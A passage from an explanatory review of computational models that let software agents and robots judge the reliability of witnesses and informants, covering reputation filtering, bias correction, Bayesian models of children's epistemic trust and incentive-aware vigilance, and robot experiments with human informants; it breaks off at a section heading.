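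Wang and colleagues also report that the method lowers trust in a witness who multiplies her evidence tenfold. But their formula seems to score such a witness higher than an accurate one when she reports the right proportion of successes. If the true experience is 4 good outcomes and 1 bad, an accurate report scores 0.82, while an inflated report of 40 good and 10 bad scores 0.94 because its curve is narrower.

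Their other aim was to avoid settings that a designer has to guess, such as the forgetting factor. The agent treats its own old record of a provider as one more witness. If the old record predicts the provider's latest conduct well, the agent keeps more of it. Otherwise, it forgets faster. On the ratings of five Amazon sellers, this method had an average error of 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed factor. The gain is small, but a designer would have to find the best fixed factor by trial and error. The tests of trust in witnesses, however, still used a fixed factor.

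### Discarding outliers

An agent with no record of its witnesses can still compare their reports with each other. In 2004, Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter that does this, which Teacy and colleagues compared with TRAVOS. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the agent represents each witness's report as a beta distribution and combines all the reports into one estimate. If that estimate falls far into the tail of a witness's distribution, the agent discards that witness's report.

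The filter is most useful early on. In the first ten days of one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, when 30% of the buyers were dishonest and none had much experience, it identified dishonest advisers much better than TRAVOS did. But it depends on an honest majority. If half the witnesses report eight good outcomes and no bad ones, and the other half report the reverse, the pooled estimate is 0.5. This is in the tail of every curve, so the agent discards all the reports.

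The filter can also misjudge buyers when all the ratings agree. If a seller has 500 good ratings and no bad ones, the pooled estimate is 0.998. A buyer who contributed just one of those ratings has a curve with 99% of its area below 0.995. The filter therefore treats this buyer as dishonest, although the buyer agrees with everyone else and has only had less experience.

Zhang and colleagues favour a method, designed by Zhang and Cohen, in which the agent judges an adviser partly by its own record of her and partly by how well she agrees with other advisers. The agent relies more on its own record as that record grows. This method did best overall in their tests, where they had set its main weight to the value that worked best. It did worse when 40% of the buyers were dishonest, because the agent still gave some weight to public opinion.

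### Reinterpreting a biased report

In all these methods, an agent gives less weight, or none, to reports from a witness it finds biased. Haghpanah and desJardins (2012) object in *PRep* that this wastes evidence, because an agent that knows how a witness distorts her reports can undo the distortion. In their model, an optimistic witness changes each bad outcome into a good one with a fixed probability ω, and a pessimistic witness does the reverse. The agent deals with a trustee, asks the witness about the same trustee and compares the two records. It then uses Bayes' rule to choose among 15 types of witness: one honest, seven optimistic and seven pessimistic, with ω ranging from 0.1 to 0.7.

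An optimist who has had *n* dealings will, on average, report

reported good = true good + ω × (n − true good).

Solving for the true number gives

true good = (reported good − ωn) / (1 − ω).

Suppose a courier reports half of all wrong directions as right, so ω is 0.5. She reports 14 good and 6 bad dealings with a doorman the robot has never met. The table shows what the robot would conclude from this report under four methods. For discounting, her record is four good reports and two bad, so *t* is 0.5. For TRAVOS, the robot's own dealings after her earlier reports in the same bin went well 8 times in 20, so ρ is about 0.035. For PRep, the robot has learned ω correctly.

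| Method | Good outcomes counted | Bad outcomes counted | Estimate for the doorman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling at face value | 14 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Discounting | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TRAVOS | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| PRep | 8 | 12 | 0.41 |

A robot that takes the report at face value will follow the doorman on an ordinary errand, since 0.68 is just above the threshold of 0.67. The other methods all prevent this mistake. But a robot that discounts the report still prefers this doorman to a stranger, whom it would rate at 0.5, even though the doorman is wrong more often than right. With TRAVOS, the robot learns almost nothing from the report. Its log already shows that when this courier's figures suggest about 70%, the true figure is nearer 40%. TRAVOS uses that log only to decide how much of the report to keep, while PRep uses it to correct the report.

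Haghpanah and desJardins compared PRep with TRAVOS in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The agent and ten witnesses each played ten rounds with the same target, and about 41% of the witnesses were honest. PRep's average error in estimating the target's competence was 0.043, compared with 0.078 for TRAVOS, and its average payoff per round was 2.26, compared with 2.09. PRep's advantage disappeared when the agent had played about 30 rounds with the target, because it hardly needed the witnesses' reports by then. The test also favored PRep because the simulated witnesses distorted their reports in exactly the way the model assumes.

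An agent can't always learn a witness's bias. If a target always cooperates, an optimistic witness has no bad outcomes to report as good, so it looks honest. In a test with 100 witnesses whose biases were spread evenly, PRep classed about 28 as honest when the true number was around 7. Checking each witness on several targets reduces the problem.

The correction also magnifies chance variation in the report. With ω at 0.5, one extra good outcome in the report adds two to the corrected count, and a report of fewer than 10 good outcomes in 20 gives a negative count. PRep still treats the corrected outcomes as if the agent had seen them itself, which makes the agent too certain. A mistaken ω does more harm. If the courier in the example were honest, the same correction would make a fairly good doorman look bad.

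Haghpanah and desJardins assume that the witness doesn't know which targets the agent has already met, and that she distorts her reports about every target in the same way. A witness who knew which targets the agent had met could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

### Witnesses with different standards

A witness can mislead an agent without being dishonest or mistaken. Suppose a courier on foot rates directions that include stairs as good, while the wheeled robot rates them as a failure. TRAVOS will discount her reports as it would a liar's, because they don't predict the robot's outcomes. This protects the robot but also discards what she knows about doormen in buildings without stairs. PRep would class her as an optimist and apply the same correction to all her reports, so it would underrate those doormen and overrate the ones in buildings with stairs.

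The outlier filter does worst here. If most witnesses walk, it may discard the report from the only other robot on wheels, whose standards are the relevant ones. Witnesses would do better to report specific facts rather than overall judgments. Zhang and colleagues describe a file-sharing model by Wang and Vassileva that rates providers separately on download speed, file quality and file type. It also compares the user's model of a provider with the adviser's when updating trust in the adviser. The robot could similarly ask whether a route had stairs and decide for itself whether the direction was good.

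### Reports that share one origin

Adding up reports makes sense only if each describes different dealings. Suppose a courier gets three wrong directions from a doorman and tells four colleagues, who each repeat the story as their own. The robot receives five reports of the same three failures and counts 15 failures. Its estimate of the doorman's reliability falls to 1/17, or 0.06, when the evidence supports 1/5, or 0.20.

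Checking witnesses' records doesn't reveal when five of them are repeating the same true story, because all five may have excellent records. Filtering out outliers makes the problem worse, since the copies agree with each other and an independent report that differs may look like the outlier.

Jøsang and Ismail require that no report be counted more than once. Yu and Singh meet this requirement by having agents pass on only their own experiences, without mixing in other agents' reports. They point out that rumours can otherwise spread, with agents holding an opinion only because they heard it from someone else. Wang and colleagues likewise add up reports only when the chains of witnesses that delivered them don't overlap.

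These rules depend on witnesses saying truthfully where their information came from. They also don't prevent double counting when two witnesses report the same event first-hand. If the doorman sends two couriers to the wrong entrance together, each can honestly report one failure, and the robot will count two.

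## How can an agent tell an ignorant informant from a deceptive one?

A single reliability score can't distinguish an ignorant informant from a deceptive one when both have the same record. Suppose a building has a front and a back entrance, and two doormen have each sent the delivery robot to the wrong one three times. The beta formula gives both a trust estimate of 1/5, but one doorman was guessing and had bad luck, while the other knows the building and is misdirecting the robot on purpose. The robot should ignore the guesser's next direction, which has an even chance of being right, and do the opposite of what the deceiver says.

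With a long enough record, the guesser's score would drift back to one half and the two scores would differ, but the robot often has to decide sooner. The score also doesn't show what would happen if circumstances changed. For example, a floor plan would correct the guesser's errors but not the deceiver's.

To tell ignorance from deception, an agent needs a model of why informants say what they say. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) presents such a model to explain how young children choose whom to believe, and roboticists have since built robots on the same idea.

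### A model of knowledge and helpfulness

The model gives each informant two hidden properties, knowledge and helpfulness, which correspond to competence and intent. A third hidden variable, the informant's belief, links these to what the informant says. Most of the experiments behind the model are about names for objects, so informants' statements are called "labels", but pointing to an entrance works the same way.

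An informant produces a label in two steps. First comes the belief. A knowledgeable informant believes the true answer, while an ignorant one picks at random from the *n* possible answers. Then the informant chooses what to say:

P(label | belief, *h*) ∝ P(listener comes to share the belief | label)ʰ,

where *h* is 1 for a helpful informant and −1 for an unhelpful one. A helpful informant therefore favours the label most likely to pass on the belief, and an unhelpful one avoids it. The definition is circular, because the listener's reaction depends on how the listener expects the informant to choose, so Shafto and colleagues solved it numerically. The resulting behaviour is simple: helpful informants usually say what they believe, and unhelpful ones usually say something else. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, replaced "usually" with "always",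 which gives the following four types.

| Informant | What the informant says | Chance it is true, two answers | Chance it is true, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | The true answer | 100% | 100% |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | A false answer | 0% | 0% |
| Ignorant and helpful | A guess | 50% | 25% |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | Anything but the guess | 50% | 25% |

An informant who is only guessing is right equally often whether it is helpful or unhelpful, so an agent cannot tell the two apart from any record of right and wrong answers. This is a small example of how hard it generally is to tell people's errors from their aims by behaviour alone.

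The listener reasons backwards from the label with Bayes' rule:

P(answer, knowledge, helpfulness | label) ∝ P(label | answer, knowledge, helpfulness) × P(answer) × P(knowledge) × P(helpfulness).

The first term on the right adds up the probabilities over every belief the informant might hold. The label is evidence about the informant if the listener already knows the answer, and about the answer if the listener already knows what the informant is like. A listener who knows neither can still learn something about both from the label.

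### A worked example

A new doorman starts work at the building with two entrances. The robot gives him an 80% chance of knowing the right entrance and, independently, an 80% chance of being helpful. Of 100 such doormen, 64 would be knowledgeable and helpful, 16 knowledgeable and unhelpful, 16 ignorant and helpful, and 4 ignorant and unhelpful.

He sends the robot to the front, and the back turns out to be correct. None of the 64 would have done that. All 16 deceivers (those who know the answer and mislead) would have, and so would half of the 20 ignorant doormen. The probability that he is a deceiver is therefore

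16 / (16 + 10) ≈ 62%.

If he is wrong three times in a row, only an eighth of the ignorant doormen, or 2.5, would match his record, so the probability that he is a deceiver rises to 16 / 18.5, or 86%. If he is a deceiver, his next direction will be wrong, and if he is guessing, it has an even chance of being wrong. His answers are now useful because the opposite of what he says is right with a probability of 93%.

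These figures depend heavily on the priors. If *K* is the prior for knowledge and *H* the prior for helpfulness, then after *m* wrong directions and no right ones

P(deceiver) = K(1 − H) / (K(1 − H) + (1 − K) / 2ᵐ).

| Prior for knowledge | Prior for helpfulness | Deceiver, after one error | Deceiver, after three errors | Opposite of next direction is right, after three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
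| 0.8 | 0.8 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 29% | 62% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 29% | 62% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 9% | 29% | 64% |

A robot that expects most people to be helpful, or many to be ignorant, attributes the errors to ignorance. On the ordinary errand, acting on a direction is worthwhile only if it is right more than 67% of the time. The robots in the top three rows should therefore do the opposite of what the doorman says, while the robot in the bottom row, which has seen the same three errors, should find its own way.

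Errors are weaker evidence of deceit when there are four entrances instead of two, because a guesser is wrong three times in four. With the original priors, the probability of deceit is 52% after one error and 65% after three. Reversing the answer is also less useful, since ruling out one entrance still leaves three to choose from.

The robot can learn about doormen before it tries an entrance. Suppose four new doormen answer independently, and three say "front" while one says "back". Under the original priors, each doorman has a 74% chance of being right, so the front entrance has an 89% chance of being correct. The probability that the doorman who said "back" is a deceiver rises from 16% to 55%, and for each of the others it falls to 7%.

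The example treats knowledge and helpfulness as fixed. In the full model, both can vary from one occasion to the next, and each informant has one rate of being helpful and another of being knowledgeable. The listener's expectations about these rates are beta distributions, each with a bias (the expected rate) and a strength (the number of imaginary past interactions the expectation is equivalent to). For helpfulness, a bias of 0.6 with a strength of 1 is like having seen 0.6 of a helpful act and 0.4 of an unhelpful one.

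### How well the model fits children

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published sets of results from four-year-olds.

- **Past accuracy.** Pasquini and colleagues had two people name familiar objects and then let the child choose which of them to ask about a new one. Children clearly preferred a person who was always right to one who was always wrong. The preference was weaker when the better informant was right 75% of the time and the other 25%.
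- **Familiarity.** Corriveau and Harris paired the child's own preschool teacher with a stranger. Children preferred the teacher at first, but switched to the stranger if the teacher then misnamed familiar objects and the stranger named them correctly.
- **Consensus.** When three people out of four agreed on which new object a word referred to, children sided with the majority. Later they slightly preferred a member of that majority to the dissenter.
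- **Declared deceit.** In an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. All the children followed the puppet at first. After an adult warned them that it was a big liar, about 77% chose the other cup.

The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82 across the four sets, with a bias of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness. That is a good fit for so few settings, but some of the four results are weaker tests of the model than others. The researchers fitted the two biases to the accuracy and consensus experiments. They set both biases to 0.95 for the teacher and helpfulness to 0.1 for the liar, so the reversal in the last experiment follows almost directly from the low helpfulness setting. Fitting the biases to the accuracy experiment alone gave an overall correlation of 0.72, and fitting them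 to the consensus experiment alone gave 0.63.

Three-year-olds behaved much like four-year-olds in the first three experiments, though less decisively. In the fourth, they kept following the puppet after the warning. Shafto and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger expectation that people are helpful, which a warning has to overcome. The bias that best fitted the three-year-olds was 0.9 with a strength of 3, equivalent to 2.7 helpful acts and 0.3 unhelpful ones.

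The researchers acknowledge that three-year-olds may also not know what "liar" means. They point to another experiment, in which four-year-olds preferred a person who named objects correctly to one who only drew attention to them, while three-year-olds did not. A child who assumes that everyone is helpful would learn little from seeing correct answers. But the fit could not have shown a change in expectations about knowledge, because the researchers fixed the knowledge bias at the four-year-olds' value.

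Eaves and Shafto removed that restriction. They took 11 studies with 24 conditions and participants from eight months old to adulthood, and searched 4,000 random combinations of settings for the ones that best reproduced each condition. They then used a statistical method that assumes little about the shape of a relationship to see which settings varied with age. The expectation of helpfulness varied with age, while expectations about knowledge did not change markedly. At 18 months, the best-fitting settings implied that nearly everyone is helpful, but by five and a half years this expectation had weakened to near neutral.

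In one of the studies, an informant hid a sticker under one of two cups and pointed to the wrong cup ten times in a row. Younger children were fooled more often than children close to four, though they learned gradually, as the model predicts for someone who strongly expects help. They did much better when the informant put a marker on the cup instead of pointing. Eaves and Shafto suggest that children associate help more strongly with pointing than with markers, but only one study supports this.

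The analysis gave every condition its own four settings, so a close fit to any single study means little. The evidence is the trend across ages, which depends partly on the choice of studies. Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that they included experiments designed to show children learning about unhelpful people. They also left out about two dozen studies that the model couldn't handle without new assumptions, including those on expertise and on informants who admit their ignorance. The trend supports the view that children's reasoning about intent develops with age, but a different set of studies might show that their reasoning about knowledge develops too.

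### Do children only count correct answers?

A simpler account is that children follow whoever has been right before and have no theory of why. In an earlier comparison that Eaves and Shafto describe, a version of the model without helpfulness fitted three-year-olds better than the full version did, which gives this account some support at that age. The full version fitted four-year-olds better.

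In *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) tested whether children consider more than accuracy when they judge informants. They used two equally accurate puppets. One named the toy animal under a cup before lifting the cup, and the other named it afterwards. Of 64 four- and five-year-olds, 69% judged that the puppet who spoke before lifting the cup had peeked earlier, and 75% thought that this puppet would know what was under a cup neither had touched. When the puppets later disagreed about such a cup, 75% of another 32 children believed the one who had spoken before lifting.

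These children couldn't have formed that preference by counting correct answers, so they were reasoning about how the puppets came to know the answers. It is less clear how precise their reasoning was, because they still tended to say that the puppet who had peeked would know what was there after the experimenter secretly replaced the last animal. Neither puppet tried to mislead anyone, so the experiments don't show that children were reasoning about intent.

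An informant's confidence is another clue. Someone who is wrong after saying "I'm guessing" has shown better self-knowledge than someone who is wrong after saying "I know." Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy "calibration." Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues studied it in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, using a machine that played music when certain blocks touched it. An informant recommended one of two blocks, saying either that she knew or that she was guessing, and a demonstration then showed that only the other block worked. Later, whichever she had said, she confidently recommended one of two new blocks.

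Adults trusted an informant less if she had been confident when she was wrong. When the demonstration had been clear-cut, the odds that they followed her second recommendation were about a third as high if she had been sure the first time as if she had been guessing. Their choices fitted a Bayesian model in which the learner tracks both an informant's general knowledge and her self-knowledge. Four-year-olds in an earlier version of the task fitted a model in which the learner tracks accuracy but ignores calibration, and three-year-olds gave only weak signs of tracking even accuracy. In a new experiment, 145 four-year-olds saw two informants. Of those who watched both make the same mistake, one confidently and one as a guess, about 55% afterwards favoured one informant over the other, which is close to chance.

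These results favour the simpler account for young children, at least where confidence is concerned. They don't bear directly on deceit, because the model of Gelpí and colleagues has no variable for intent, but the researchers also cite relevant work by Ronfard and Lane. In a sticker-finding game, young children correctly rejected the advice of someone who was always wrong, yet many said she was less smart, while adults thought she was deceiving them on purpose. A child can therefore choose the opposite cup, as Shafto's model predicts, without attributing any bad intention, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the child thinks the informant is deceptive.

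### What the adviser stands to gain

In Shafto's model, helpfulness has no cause. Real advisers often mislead because they profit from it, and a listener who knows about the profit can be careful before the first lie. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed a Bayesian account of such caution, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) develops and tests it. The adviser cares about a mixture of two rewards:

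joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward.

The number λ measures the adviser's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The adviser tends to recommend the option with the highest joint reward, and β measures how reliably it does so. The listener infers from the recommendation how good the option really is.

Suppose the robot has no view on which of two repair shops is better and asks the doorman. One of the shops pays him a commission worth as much to him as the better repair is to the robot, and he recommends that shop. If β is 5 and the doorman expects the robot to follow his advice, the model gives these probabilities that the recommended shop is better.

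| Doorman's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 98% |

The commission gives the selfish doorman a reason to recommend the shop whether or not it is good, so his advice carries almost no information about the shop's quality. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". The commission hardly matters for the benevolent doorman.

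In the first experiment, 626 American adults judged advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. For credit cards, the adviser was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner and received a referral bonus of between $0 and $1,000. People discounted advice more as the bonus rose, but less so when the adviser was close to them. Average judgments across the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in all three settings.

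However, a much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained as much of the variation in individual answers as the Bayesian model (about 32%) and scored slightly better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how benevolence changes the effect of an incentive.

The second experiment, with 555 adults, separated the Bayesian model from the crude rule more clearly by linking the rewards. The referral bonus, for instance, was now split between the adviser and the person who took the card. The Bayesian model predicts that a larger bonus would then make people trust the advice more, and it did. The correlations were about 0.96 for the Bayesian model and negative for the crude rule. Changing a minus to a plus would make the rule fit this experiment, but no single version of it fits both. The researchers had explained the link between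 the rewards in advance and excluded 83 people who didn't understand it, so the result shows how people reason once they understand the incentives, not how readily they notice them.

Participants in both experiments responded to imagined advisers. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* describes a two-player online game with real advisers, in which a competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and made advice less influential. The incentive model is useful to an artificial agent mainly because it works at a first meeting, without a record of past lies. But the agent must know what the adviser gains and roughly how benevolent the adviser is.

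### What these models leave out

An agent can identify only the kinds of informant its designer thought of. In the worked example, ignorant people guess at random, so the agent suspects deceit when someone is wrong every time. Suppose, though, that old signs mislead nine in ten people who don't know the site. With the original priors, three wrong directions would then make deceit only 58% likely instead of 86%. Eaves and Shafto allow for uneven guesses like these, but someone still has to build the signs' effect into the model.

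Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose that the reasoner instead generate candidate accounts of what a person has seen and heard, and from whom, and keep the one that best explains the person's behaviour. An account that included the signs would clear the doorman. So far the proposal is a formal specification with a program that shows it can run, and it leaves many of the formulas open.

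Researchers have also applied these models to very few informants at once. The consensus experiment had four, and the calculation assumed that they weren't colluding. Even small cases can require a lot of computation. In one study where the size of an informant's errors mattered, calculating exact probabilities would have meant adding up more than 10¹⁷ terms, so Eaves and Shafto estimated the probabilities by random sampling.

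An informant can also deceive without saying anything false. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Because every statement is true, a model that recognises deceit by false labels would class the investigator as knowledgeable and helpful.

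Deceivers also tell the truth some of the time. In the version with fixed types, a single correct direction reduces the probability that the doorman is a deceiver to zero. In the full model, each correct direction only raises the estimate of how often he is helpful, but after a long honest record the model would still treat a lie as a rare lapse. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive, and leave such informants to future work. The incentive model could help if the robot knew what the doorman stood to gain, but he can conceal this. A selfish doorman may gain nothing by lying about an ordinary parcel and a great deal by diverting the blood sample.

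## How does a robot estimate the reliability of the people it works with?

A robot that works with the same people every day can keep a record of each one. Some robots use these records to judge what people tell them, and others use them to judge whether people can and will help with a task. Both kinds use similar arithmetic, but researchers have considered deceit from the start when designing the first kind, while mostly assuming that people mean well when designing the second.

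### A network for each informant

Patacchiola and Cangelosi published a model in 2016 that gives a robot a separate Bayesian network for every informant. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows leading to it. Patacchiola (2018), in *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, explains the model through a game in which someone hides a sticker in one of two boxes, *a* or *b*. The network has four variables: where the informant believes the sticker is, where the informant points, where the robot believes the sticker is, and where the robot looks. Where the informant points depends on the informant's belief, and where the robot looks depends on its own belief and on where the informant points.

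The game comes from an experiment by Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman with 90 children aged three, four and five. The children watched an adult advise somebody who was looking for the sticker. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from trickers, and the three-year-olds followed almost every suggestion. Children who scored higher on a theory of mind test tended to do better in the game, with a correlation of 0.34.

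Patacchiola simulated a child who has seen six episodes with a helper and six with a tricker, with the sticker in each box half the time. The model learns by counting, and it starts every count at one, as the beta formula does. In three of the helper's episodes the sticker was in *a* and the helper pointed to *a*, so

P(look in *a* | robot believes *a*, helper points to *a*) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

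The helper never pointed to *a* when the sticker was in *b*, so the model has no evidence for that combination and leaves its probability at 0.5. In a new round the robot doesn't know where the sticker is and gives each box an even chance. If the helper points to *a*, the probability of looking there is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65,

and the robot follows the suggestion. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the tricker, so the robot looks in the other box.

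A plain beta model is simpler than the network and would lead to the same two decisions. Its estimate is 7/8 after six helpful episodes and 1/8 after six misleading ones. The network's estimates are less extreme because it counts the two boxes separately and includes in its average a combination that never occurs. Even unlimited helpful episodes would raise the network's estimate only to 0.75, which is too low for the delivery robot's blood sample.

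The network also estimates the informant's belief. If the robot knows that the sticker is in *a*, it gives a 62% probability that the tricker will point to *b*, and a 57% probability that the tricker believes the sticker is in *a*. It therefore represents the tricker as probably knowing the answer and probably hiding it.

However, this estimate doesn't affect where the robot looks, because the informant's belief can influence the robot's choice only through the pointing, which the robot has already seen when it chooses. In the version that stands for a child with a mature theory of mind, the robot records every wrong suggestion as a case in which the informant believed the opposite of what they indicated. It doesn't infer from evidence that the tricker is lying, and an informant who made an honest mistake would get the same entry. Unlike the knowledge-and-helpfulness model of Shafto and colleagues,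 which distinguishes guessers from deceivers, this model treats anyone who is wrong as a deceiver.

The version that represents a younger child records the tricker's belief as matching the tricker's suggestion. Its probabilities for the tricker are therefore the same as for the helper, so it follows both. The younger children did the same, but the recording rule guarantees this result in the model. Patacchiola acknowledges that the model doesn't explain where the children's bias comes from.

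### Playing the game with people

Vinanzi and colleagues built the same network into Pepper, a humanoid robot, and had it play against people one at a time across a table. The robot photographed each informant's face so that it could recognise them later. The informant put the sticker on one of two marked positions and told the robot where to look. For the first six rounds, the robot followed every suggestion, checked with its camera whether the sticker was there, and stored the episode. After that, it used its network for that informant to decide whether to follow each suggestion, and it added every new round to the record.

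The researchers told each informant to act as either a helper, who always revealed the right position, or a tricker, who always gave wrong advice. With the mature version of the model, the robot followed the helper's suggestions and looked in the opposite place from the one the tricker suggested. With the immature version, it followed the tricker's advice. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, so the experiment shows that the system works with live informants but not how often it fails.

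These people tried to fool the robot by lying every time, which is the easiest strategy to detect. An informant who misled the robot half the time would leave the network at 0.5, where it can only choose at random. The robot also saw the sticker's true position after every round, so it never had to estimate reliability without knowing the right answer.

### A first estimate for strangers

When Pepper doesn't recognise a face, it has no network for that person. Vinanzi and colleagues therefore gave the robot an episodic memory, which stores individual past events, so that it could build a network for the stranger from remembered episodes with other people.

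They wanted memories to fade with time, but surprising events to fade more slowly. Each episode therefore gets an importance value:

importance = | information in the episode − entropy of that informant's record | / (time since the episode + 1).

The information in an episode is −log₂ of its probability, so rarer episodes carry more information. Entropy is the average information per episode over the whole record. An episode scores highly if it carries much more information than that informant's average.

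Suppose an informant has helped the robot nine times and misled it once. Ignoring the sticker's position, a helpful episode carries 0.15 bits of information and the betrayal 3.32 bits, while the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the betrayal happened three time steps ago, its importance is (3.32 − 0.47) / 4 = 0.71. A helpful episode of the same age scores (0.47 − 0.15) / 4 = 0.08. The robot makes three copies of any episode that scores above 0.6, two copies above 0.3 and one copy above 0.005, and it forgets the rest. It would therefore store three copies of the betrayal and one of each helpful episode, so the betrayal would make up about a quarter of its memories of this person instead of a tenth. If the proportions in the record stayed the same, the robot would forget a helpful episode after 63 time steps and the betrayal after about 570.

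A forgetting factor treats good and bad outcomes alike, so this differs from the beta model. But the formula makes the robot remember surprising outcomes more strongly, whether they are good or bad. If someone who usually tricks the robot helps it once, the robot remembers that help as strongly as it would remember a betrayal by a friend.

To build the stranger's network, the robot draws five of the copied episodes at random and adds a mirror image of each, with the two positions swapped. The researchers chose ten episodes in total so that the first impression would be firm but experience could still change it. They tested the method only in simulation. For each of five sets of eight informants, ranging from all helpers to all trickers, a simulated robot met the informants and then generated 100 networks for newcomers. Robots tended to trust the newcomer if most of the informants they had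 met were helpers, but not if most were trickers.

The robot's first impression of a stranger may be too firm, because it treats memories of other people as if they were dealings with this one. Its trust turns negative only when an informant's misleading episodes outnumber the helpful ones, so a stranger who starts with ten borrowed helpful episodes could mislead the robot ten times before it stopped favouring their suggestions. If an agent used the beta formula with a flat prior, its trust would drop below one half after the first wrong suggestion. Borrowing evidence makes sense if the newcomer resembles the people the robot already knows, but the robot in this model cannot check whether they do.

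### Learning words from a reliable speaker

In the sticker game, the robot uses trust to choose an action. Patacchiola's thesis also describes a robot that uses trust to decide what to learn. The study used the iCub, a child-sized humanoid, to reproduce an experiment by Koenig and Harris in which two people gave young children conflicting names for new objects.

An experimenter first acted as a caregiver and taught the robot the names of six common objects, such as a ball and a cup. The robot started with a 99% expectation that the caregiver was reliable. Two informants then named some of the same objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The robot updated an informant's reputation only when it was confident that it knew the object's name, which it judged by how evenly its beliefs were spread over the possible answers. Agreement with the robot raised the informant's reputation,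 and disagreement lowered it.

When the two informants later gave different names to an unfamiliar object, a Bayesian network calculated a "cost" from each informant's reputation, the robot's confidence, and whether the robot agreed with that informant. The robot learned from this cost instead of a reward. Disagreeing with a reliable informant produced a high cost, so the robot adopted that informant's name for the object. An unreliable informant's suggestion had no effect if the robot didn't know the answer.

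Patacchiola ran this version 25 times. Another 25 runs modeled three-year-olds by giving the unreliable informant as much weight as the reliable one.

| | Identified the unreliable informant | Used the reliable informant's name for a new object (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 83% | 2.11 |
| Robot, standard version | 76% | 2.00 |
| Three-year-olds | 74% | 1.19 |
| Robot, equal-weight version | 76% | 1.40 |

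The equal-weight robot had identified who was unreliable but didn't use that information when it learned new words, and the three-year-olds showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that remembering someone's record and acting on it are separate steps. The match is weaker evidence about what the children were thinking, because Patacchiola produced the pattern by disconnecting those steps in the robot. The later Thrive architecture combines the same main parts, and its designers used it on the iCub to reproduce two psychological experiments.

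The most useful feature for a working robot is that it can judge informants without seeing the true answer each time, by comparing what they say with what it already knows. This makes its first teacher very important. If the caregiver had taught it the wrong name for a cup, the robot would have rated everyone who later used the right name as less reliable.

### Asking office workers for help

A robot that needs help with a task has to predict whether a person will be there to ask and will know the answer, as well as whether they will tell the truth. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, studied a robot that loses track of its position in an office building and can ask the occupant of a nearby office where it is. They gave each occupant an availability, which is the chance of getting any answer, and an accuracy, which is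 the chance that an answer is correct. If an occupant has an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5, the robot gets a right answer 35% of the time, a wrong one 35% of the time and no answer 30% of the time.

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the robot is unsure what situation it is in. It weighs the length of each route against the chance of finding help along it. Designers normally supply all the probabilities for this kind of planning, but Rosenthal and colleagues had the robot learn the occupants' availability and accuracy while it ran errands, and replan only when an estimate had changed significantly.

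A lost robot can't be sure whose door it is at, which makes it hard to learn how often each occupant is available. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to being outside office 12 and a 20% probability to being outside office 14, and nobody answers. It lowers its availability estimate for both occupants, but the proportional reduction is four times as large for office 12. As Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate for an occupant who is always in can therefore fall because another occupant is never in, and the estimates may not settle at the true values.

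The rule for accuracy has a similar weakness. If the robot is 90% sure that it is outside office 14, and a voice correctly tells it that this is office 12, the robot mostly assumes that the occupant of office 14 has given a wrong answer. It then lowers its accuracy estimate for that person, who never spoke. Like the iCub, this robot checks what people tell it against its own beliefs, but it asks for help when those beliefs are poor.

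The researchers tested the robot's learning on a small simulated problem with two helpers. Both helpers were perfectly accurate, and they were available 70% and 40% of the time. The robot estimated their availability at 67% and 41%, but its estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to converge. A robot that ran ten errands a day would need more than three months to complete 1,000 runs, and people's habits might change in that time.

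Knowing the helpers' availability and accuracy also improved the robot's score only slightly in this test. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the right destination, lost 10 for reaching the wrong one and lost 1 for each answer it received. It could expect 5 points per run without asking anybody, because its best guess was right three times in four. A robot that knew the helpers' true availability and accuracy earned 5.58 on average. The learning robot earned 3.02, because it sometimes acted at random to gather information. A robot that always followed its current best plan earned 4.74. Rosenthal and colleagues still preferred the learning robot, because the one that always followed its best plan did very badly whenever it started on the path with the less available helper.

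They also collected real availability data from 78 offices, but used it only to plan routes. On a map of part of the building with 37 offices, the planner chose a longer route that passed more occupied rooms. The learning robot's two helpers were both simulated, and neither tried to mislead it.

### Can help, will help, busy now

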